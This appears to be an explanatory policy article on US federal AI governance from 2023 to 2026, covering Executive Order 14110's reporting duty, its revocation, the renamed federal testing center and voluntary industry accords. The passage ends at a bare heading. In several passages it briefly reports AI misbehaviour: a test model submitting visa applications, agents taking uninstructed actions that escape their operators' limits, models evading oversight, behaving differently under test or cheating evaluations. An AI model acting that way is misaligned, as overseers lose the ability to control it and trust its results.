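# The 2025 US federal shift from AI safety oversight toward AI dominance

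## How the US government can act on what AI developers disclose

In January 2025 the US federal government began to shift from overseeing AI safety to trying to win what the Trump administration, on its website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, calls a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, in which his predecessor, Joe Biden, had required developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans and safety-test results. Over the next two years his administration twice renamed the federal institute that tests AI models and tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In 2026 it restored some federal vetting. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build.

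Critics could argue that the shift took away the government's legal basis for acting on what AI developers disclose about risk, its will to act, or both. The legal argument depends on what the law allowed before and after January 2025, and the political argument depends on what officials did with the powers they had.

### What developers disclose

Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of a frontier model comes from its developer. The developer usually publishes a system card with a new model. The card reports test results and known risks, such as how much the model helps with hacking or how it behaved when testers gave it a chance to deceive them. The company also publishes a more general safety framework, where it explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Incident reports come after a model has done something its developer did not intend.

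The developer writes all of these documents and picks many of the tests. A company seldom has much reason to exaggerate its product's dangers to officials who might restrict it, so its admissions deserve to be taken seriously. A system card that reports no problems is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nobody ran the right test.

In October 2026, a White House task force on AI took up its first case, which concerned a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications. The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred term for AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". One of them, the defense undersecretary Emil Michael, took on building a system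 through which companies would give early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and no federal statute on frontier models backed the officials' demand for prompt reports.

### Four kinds of instrument

The government can seek disclosure from AI developers through a statute, an agency regulation, an executive order or a voluntary commitment. These differ in whether they bind companies and in how easy they are to undo.

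A statute lasts longest, because only a later statute can change it unless a court strikes it down. Congress passes it, normally with the president's signature, and it can impose duties on companies directly, set penalties and give powers to agencies. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute on the safety of frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. In late November, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that attributed the delay to the slow pace of legislating and to committees fighting over jurisdiction. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI, all of them still proposals.

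An agency regulation also has the force of law, but only within a power that Congress has delegated. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (A Better Balance, 2017) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that without such a grant, a federal agency "literally has no power to act". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency ordinarily publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and explains its final choice, and a court can set the result aside. Repeal usually takes the same steps, so a new administration may need a year or more to get rid of a finished regulation. New leadership can drop an unfinished one without going through those steps.

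An executive order is a written directive from the president, addressed mainly to the agencies he runs. It needs no vote in Congress and no public comment, but it cannot create new power over private companies by itself. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a primer for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if its authority comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone. Presidents usually rely on an existing statute. In April 2020, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, to keep meat and poultry plants running through the pandemic. Biden's order on AI used the same act as the basis for its reporting requirement.

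The leading case on these limits is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Courts still use the scale that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. A president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorization. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. When the president acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". A presidential order that required AI developers to obtain a license, with no statute behind it, would fall in the zone of twilight at best. National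 security can improve a president's odds. As Richards notes, the Supreme Court read a statutory grant broadly in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), but that case concerned entry from abroad, and courts may defer less on purely domestic questions.

An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but any successor can revoke it immediately and without consulting anyone, unless Congress has written it into statute. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Biden's order on AI was always open to the same treatment, and Trump's orders are too.

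Voluntary commitments are not legally binding. The main recent one is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signers left open turning these steps into law later, and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord set no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and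 announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty under the accord, though it risks embarrassment and the anger of the White House, which may matter a good deal.

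A single measure can fall into more than one category. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives agencies binding instructions but only offers developers a voluntary way to show the government new models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing, but asks whether officials might still use the review to "impose soft mandates." Outsiders will find that hard to check. The White House finalized its voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

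### Duty to report, power to restrict, political will

A duty to report legally requires a developer to give the government information about a model. A power to restrict is legal authority to delay, limit or forbid a model's development or release. People often call both "oversight", but a government can have either one alone. Biden's order, for instance, required companies to report but gave no official the authority to stop a model whose test results looked alarming.

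ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares federal AI testing with car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards for manufacturers. The federal institute for testing AI runs roughly similar tests on models that developers agree to share, but it has no authority to prescribe standards or keep a model off the market.

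The government can also restrict a model when developers have no general duty to report. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter instructing it to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody, according to the commentary *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The department had used export controls, which limit foreign access to sensitive goods and technology, rather than a statute specific to frontier AI. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council,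 described the step as "unprecedented".

Political will means officials' readiness to use a power they have or seek one they lack, and their conduct is a better guide to it than their speeches. When the White House presented the September accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Yet in June the same administration had taken two models away from their users. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) described that episode as showing "a new level of influence over AI" and reported that OpenAI had agreed to let officials screen the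 users of its own new model. An administration can evidently be willing to use an existing power forcefully but unwilling to ask Congress for a new one.

If a developer discloses that its model can do something dangerous and the government does nothing, the report may have reached no one with authority over the model. Or officials may have had the authority but judged the danger tolerable or chosen not to act. These cases look much the same from outside, but only the first is a gap in the law. The three bills before Congress in December 2026 would close that gap, though no bill can guarantee that officials will use their authority. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

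### Federal and state law

States can legislate too, and California and New York have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers. Whether such laws survive depends partly on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute, or by implication. According to a Duke University guide (2022), implied preemption can occur when Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room to act, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs a federal goal. Congress can also add a savings clause, which protects chosen kinds of state law. A regulation can preempt state law only within the power that Congress delegated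 to the agency, and an executive order can do so only if it is itself valid. Because there is no federal statute on frontier safety, state disclosure laws have little to conflict with, and a president cannot simply cancel them by order. He can try indirect pressure, but that has limits as well. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that Trump could not, by executive order, withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies, because Congress controls spending and had not delegated that choice to him.

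### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI. |
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute. |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| 3 June 2025 | Commerce renames the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. |
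| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan. |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs a disclosure law for frontier developers. |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs a disclosure law for frontier developers. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary review of new models. |
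| 12 June 2026 | Commerce restricts access to two Anthropic models. |
| 30 June 2026 | Commerce lifts those restrictions. |
| July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. |
| August 2026 | The White House finalizes its voluntary testing framework. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. |
| Autumn 2026 | The testing center becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. |
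| 15 October 2026 | The Super Intelligence Force holds its first official meeting. |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win control of Congress from January 2027. |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House publishes the first deadlines under the September accord. |
| 4 December 2026 | Three frontier AI bills are before Congress, none of them enacted. |

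## The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and most of it covers how federal agencies should study, buy, use or give guidance on AI. But in Section 4.2, Biden told the commerce secretary to demand information from the companies that build the largest models.

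### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a dual-use foundation model. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that is useful in many contexts and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous ability.

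Companies had to report on:

- **Training:** what they were doing or planning to do to train and develop such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights:** who owned and held the weights, which are the finished parameters, and how the company guarded them. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.
- **Red-team results:** what happened when testers deliberately looked for dangerous or unwanted behavior, and what the company did about it.

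The duty to report test results was narrow. Biden had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidance on red-teaming, and companies would eventually report the results of tests based on it. Until then, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons therefore had no result to report on that subject. NIST was still taking comments on a draft of its guidance in January 2025, so the interim rule applied until the order was revoked.

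The order required developers to report information "on an ongoing basis" and set no deadline before a model's release, although The Jerusalem Post wrote in its coverage of the revocation that developers had to share test results before a model reached the public. Section 4.2 gave officials no power to delay or forbid a release.

Section 4.2 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves. Biden separately told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Those rules rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

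### The computing thresholds

Officials cannot know whether a model is dangerous until somebody has trained and tested it. The order therefore used the amount of computation in training as a rough stand-in for danger. Until the commerce secretary set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

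Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second:

- All the chips together perform 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.
- Thirty days contain about 2.6 × 10^6 seconds.
- The training run therefore uses about 4 × 10^19 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

The company would reach the reporting threshold on the 29th day. The assumed speed is realistic for Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024. The chip's theoretical maximum is about 10^15 operations per second, and in practice it achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. The threshold for clusters applied to machines in one data center, connected by fast networking, with a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has almost exactly that capacity, so the two thresholds would have covered roughly the same companies.

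For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. The cluster in the example would pass it in about 42 minutes, and 100 of the same chips would take 29 days. A university laboratory or a small biotechnology company could rent 100 chips, so this part of the duty could have applied well beyond the big AI companies.

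Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Computation measures how much work went into a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. As methods improve, developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, and a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models. The order required the secretary to update the thresholds regularly. A company does, however, know roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training, so a computing threshold can give officials advance notice. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what officials care about, but it could not give them that notice.

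### Borrowing the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 relied on the president's power under the Defense Production Act to gather information. The Commerce Department explained its reading of that power in a proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Under that reading, the president may obtain information from "any person", by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated this authority to Commerce in 2012. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, uses it to survey defense suppliers.

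The department then had to explain why a study of defense suppliers should include a chatbot company's safety tests. It noted that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and argued that they will need to build frontier models into their products to stay competitive. In its view, the government therefore must know which companies are developing such models, whether an enemy could disable or manipulate the models, and whether they are reliable, because an accident with military equipment can kill people. The department said the government also needs the results of tests for dangerous abilities so that it can prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models to build weapons.

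Conservative critics objected that Congress had written the act to secure supplies in wartime and other emergencies, and that no shortage of AI justified using it. Their objection about purpose had some merit, because the last step of Commerce's argument is only distantly related to finding out whether the country can make enough of something. Biden's own staff also described the aim differently. In January 2024, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). This describes consumer protection, and a company challenging the duty in court could have quoted it as evidence that the defense rationale was a pretext.

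The defenders' best argument was the wording of the Defense Production Act. Congress let the president decide, "in his discretion", what information is necessary or appropriate, and the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. Commerce was also asking only for information, a much smaller intrusion than President Truman's 1952 seizure of steel mills. If the act did cover the reports, Biden was acting with Congress's authorization, where presidential power is strongest. But in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, which made new uses of old laws riskier.

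When Trump revoked the order, no court had ruled on whether the reporting duty was legal. A one-time survey looked fairly safe from legal challenge because the bureau had long conducted surveys. A permanent duty to report safety tests would have looked more like ordinary product regulation and been easier to challenge.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

Commerce sent its first demands on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, in a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models covered by the order. Boak reported that the companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard, so two companies could submit results that officials had no good way to compare.

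Under the Defense Production Act, Commerce generally may not publish the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company reported something alarming, or whether an official acted on it.

In September 2024, the department proposed making the survey a regular reporting requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described the January survey as a pilot. In it, the bureau's head, Alan Estevez, said the requirement would help officials "understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems".

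Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing any training run above 10^26 operations and any large computing cluster that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions about training, protection of the weights and red-team results. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and normally seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that had stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. Commerce left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

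Commerce asked for comments by 11 October. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended a voluntary channel through which company employees and third parties could also report. That would have addressed a basic weakness of the scheme, that officials would hear only from the company. Employees who thought their bosses had played down a bad result could have reported it themselves.

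### Whether the rule became final and whether any model crossed the threshold

Commerce had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) shows that it was still on the department's list of pending rules on 30 December 2024, three weeks before his term ended.

The Trump administration's regulatory agenda still listed the reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage" in September 2025, eight months after Trump had revoked the order behind it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This was probably inertia, since the same heading covers many old entries and the administration had shown no interest in completing this one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among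 Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a later agenda, does not list the rule as pending, completed or withdrawn. But the summary covers only rules on international trade, so the omission proves little. There is no sign that Commerce ever finished the rule.

It is harder to establish whether any model crossed 10^26 operations before the revocation. In September 2024, Commerce wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Although it had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, it gave a wide estimate of how many companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, from zero to 15.

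In the same month, however, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, the size in the example above. In February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3, which it had trained there. A training run of that size could well have crossed the threshold in the last weeks of Biden's term, but no public record shows whether one did. The duty to report did not depend on a finished model, because it also covered companies that were planning one.

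### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), lists Executive Order 14110 as item (ggg) among the rescinded orders. Its opening section criticizes diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism" but gives no AI-specific reason for the revocation. The White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* puts the number of orders and memoranda Trump had rescinded at 78.

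Trump gave his reason for the revocation on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He said that existing AI policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). Section 2 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for this, which became America's AI Action Plan. The law firm Linklaters (2026) read the revocation as a sign that the administration wanted lighter AI regulation.

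Commerce had estimated that quarterly reporting would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Companies might reasonably have worried more about leaks of their training plans, or about what officials would demand once they had the reports, than about this work. Trump could have kept section 4.2 even if his administration objected to the breadth of the rest of Biden's order, which covered civil rights, labor, privacy and competition as well as safety. Trump did not explain in either of his orders why the reporting duty in particular had to be revoked.

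Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. In section 5 of Executive Order 14179, Trump therefore told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review every policy, directive, regulation and order that agencies had adopted under Executive Order 14110. They were to identify anything that conflicted with the dominance policy or might obstruct it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind it, so far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime. So even if Commerce's survey still formally bound a company, officials had been told to look for a way to release it.

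This review assessed whether each measure hindered AI dominance. Reviewers did not have to consider whether it reduced a risk, although they could have argued that some safety measures help American companies by making customers trust them. Section 5 set no deadline for the review and did not require reviewers to publish their findings.

### What went and what survived

| Measure | What became of it |
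|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, including section 4.2 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. |
| The January 2024 survey | Companies had already answered it, and the instruction to keep collecting reports was gone. |
| The proposed rule on quarterly reports | It stalled. Commerce still listed it as pending in September 2025. |
| Two White House budget office memos on how agencies use and buy AI | Trump ordered their revision within 60 days, and the office replaced them in April 2025. |
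| National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security | It stayed in force until June 2026. |
| The information power in the Defense Production Act, and Commerce's authority to use it | Neither of Trump's January 2025 orders touched them. |

Biden had signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. It told defense and intelligence agencies how to adopt AI and which uses to avoid, and it relied on private developers to submit their models for testing voluntarily. Executive Order 14148 did not revoke it, but gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The memorandum remained in force for more than sixteen months after that order, but this did not preserve the reporting duty, because the memorandum imposed no such duty on companies. On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced it with NSPM-11, which Small Wars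 Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* confirms that NSPM-11 rescinded the earlier memorandum.

The day after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Commerce still had the same statutory basis for surveying AI developers under the Defense Production Act. Trump had withdrawn an instruction to use the act's information power on those developers, but Congress had created the power and Obama's 2012 order had delegated it to Commerce. Both January orders also said that they did not impair authority that the law gives to agencies. A company could still have challenged the act's use for AI, and Congress has to renew most of the act every few years.

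### A failed safety test under each set of rules

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. On 20 May, its testers find that the model gives a non-expert useful help with making a biological weapon, and that the model's safeguards do not reliably prevent this. The company plans to release the model on 20 June.

Under Biden's order, the company had to report this result because biological weapons were on the interim list of subjects. But the only reporting channel Commerce had set up by January 2025 was the 2024 survey. If the company had answered the survey before the test, it was unclear when or how it should report again. Commerce proposed its rule largely to fix this problem.

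If Commerce had made the rule final, the company would have announced the training run in an earlier quarterly notice. If it had answered the bureau's questions after the April notice by 15 May, five days before the failed test, its next notice would have been due on 15 July. The bureau would then have sent new questions, and the company would have had until mid-August to answer them, so officials might have learned of the result almost two months after the public got the model. They could have asked sooner if they had known enough to ask. Even if they had heard on 21 May, the order gave them no authority to stop the release. They could have pressed the company to wait, warned other agencies, or looked for a power in some other law.

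After the revocation, no general federal rule requires the company to tell the government about the test. It may publish the result in its system card or share it with the federal testing institute. Under Trump's June 2026 order, as printed in the Federal Register, it may also give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. A responsible company would probably do at least one of these. A company that was short of money or racing a competitor might fix what it could, release the model on time and say little.

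### How much the government lost

There is a good case that very little was lost when the order was revoked. In almost fifteen months, it had produced one survey and one unfinished rule. The order's reporting threshold was so high that, by Commerce's account, hardly any model in use exceeded it. Companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, the public would not have seen their reports, and no official could have used the order to block a model. The leading developers were already publishing system cards that contained much of the same information about dangerous abilities.

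That is a fair description of the duty in January 2025, but the duty would have covered much more as models grew. Anyone with a cluster like the one in the example could reach 10^26 operations in a month, and such clusters were becoming common. Trump ended the duty about when it would have begun to apply to each new generation of frontier models.

The reports would also have contained information that system cards usually leave out. A company has good commercial reasons not to publish its training plans six months ahead, the location of its clusters or how it protects its weights, but it can tell the government in confidence. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Section 4.2 had covered "any ongoing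 or planned activities" related to developing such models, which was probably broad enough for Commerce to ask for the same information.

Reports are useful even without a power to stop releases, because officials have other powers and need to know when to use them. Commerce said in its 2024 proposal that the information would help it decide whether to act against dangerous abilities or ensure that models were adequately protected from theft and misuse. In June 2026, the department restricted two of Anthropic's models using export controls, which do not depend on Executive Order 14110. An early report of a failed test could prompt similar action.

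A legal duty also binds companies that would not report voluntarily. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer a survey under the Defense Production Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would presumably take the risk of prison seriously. Voluntary arrangements carry no such penalties, and the companies that stay out may well be the ones whose models most need review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not include all frontier companies, and that the 2026 review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

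On balance, the second view is stronger for the period after January 2025, though it assumes that Commerce would have finished its rule and that the rule would have survived a lawsuit, and nobody can now check either assumption. The new administration could also have avoided the loss without keeping the rest of Biden's order. Commerce could have continued its surveys under the 2012 delegation, and Trump could have told it to in a short new order.

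## The AI Safety Institute and its two new names

Biden's order let the Commerce Department demand information from AI companies, but companies also provided some voluntarily. In November 2023, at Biden's direction, the department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test models that companies agreed to share. Trump kept the institute when he revoked the order. Since then, three directors have left and the institute has become less free to tell the public what it finds, but it still tests frontier models, now under its third name.

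### The institute under Biden

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, said in March 2024 that the institute would work on reducing the risks of AI models and on watermarking, which labels AI-made content so that people can recognize it. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that it also worked with allied governments on fair conditions for companies that operate in several countries. The institute wrote guidelines for developers and published a second draft of its advice on preventing misuse shortly before Trump took office.

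On 29 August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models. According to the EA Crux Project, a reference site, the first published result was a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the institute's British counterpart that November. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The testers examined how much the models could help with biology and hacking, and how well they could develop software and AI systems. Readers could then compare a developer's system card with results from outside testers.

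The institute never had regulatory power, and companies could refuse to share a model. If the institute found something alarming, it could tell the company, warn other agencies and publish the result. Publication was important because it was the only step that put pressure on a company without help from the rest of government.

The institute was also small. According to Longterm Wiki, another reference site, it started with $10 million, and the Biden administration requested $82.7 million for fiscal year 2025. Congress never provided close to that amount.

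### Losses in early 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. Longterm Wiki also records 73 layoffs around that time, but this figure covers all of NIST and does not show how many of those laid off worked on AI safety.

The administration also left the institute out of that month's international AI summit in Paris, as Axios' *Scoop: AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported in May. The omission was pointed, since the institute had helped found an international network of such bodies only the year before. Axios wrote that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, and that both Republicans and Democrats saw its work as important. Support from both parties probably helped it survive when much of Biden's other AI policy did not.

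An early draft of a press release used the name in Axios' headline and gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. Within weeks, Commerce settled on a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which omits the word "safety".

### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the center's tasks in enough detail to compare them with the institute's earlier work.

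| Subject | The institute in 2023 and 2024 | The center under Lutnick's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; "industry's primary point of contact" in government |
| Risks | Risks of advanced models generally, including fake content | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
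| Guidance | Guidelines on testing, misuse and watermarking | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Foreign models | Not among its main tasks | Evaluate rivals' models, how widely people adopt them, and any backdoors or foreign influence in them |
| Other governments | Joint tests with Britain and a network of safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and secure US dominance of international standards |
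| Power over companies | None | None |

The center would still do most of the institute's practical work, including testing models, signing voluntary agreements and writing guidance. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that lawmakers still had to give the center enough resources and authority. Carson had reason to sound pleased in public about an administration he hoped to influence, but his description largely matches the center's tasks.

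The sharpest change was in its dealings with other governments. The institute had been building common methods with foreign counterparts, and Lutnick now wanted the center to argue against foreign rules. These jobs can conflict, because a foreign regulator could use a finding that an American model is dangerous to support restricting it. The center therefore has a reason to keep such findings quiet.

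Lutnick justified the reform by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute, however, had never regulated anyone. In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory" and read the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation".

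### Loss of control and safety that nobody can verify

Developers sometimes disclose dangers that are not on Lutnick's list. A company may report that its model acted against instructions or tried to avoid oversight, which people in the field call loss of control. It may also admit that it cannot show that its model is safe, for instance because the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

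Lutnick's list left room for both subjects because he introduced it with "such as", and loss of control is demonstrable if testers can make it happen in an experiment. But he did not name loss of control, whereas Biden had listed evading human control among the dangers that defined the models in his order. Lutnick mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. A small center was likely to work first on the few priorities he had named.

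The center explicitly took up loss of control again in October 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents (AI systems that can carry out a task by themselves, using software tools) got out of their makers' control. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the center wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or the means of human oversight. The definition excludes attacks in which a hacker directs the agent. It would cover much of what developers had disclosed that summer.

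The agencies recommend ten practices, including designing technical controls and checking containment before restarting an agent. The ninth is to notify the government, and the tenth is to share information publicly. All ten are voluntary, as Townsend (2026) also stresses in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

An admission that safety cannot be verified fits the mission less well, because it points to missing evidence, while "demonstrable risks" suggests a danger that somebody has already shown. The center has still worked on the underlying measurement problem. It has published research on agents that cheat on evaluations, as well as NIST AI 800-3, a paper on drawing statistically valid conclusions from test results. This work can help officials judge how far to trust a test, but it doesn't give them a procedure for handling a model whose developer cannot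 make a convincing case that it is safe.

### What the center published

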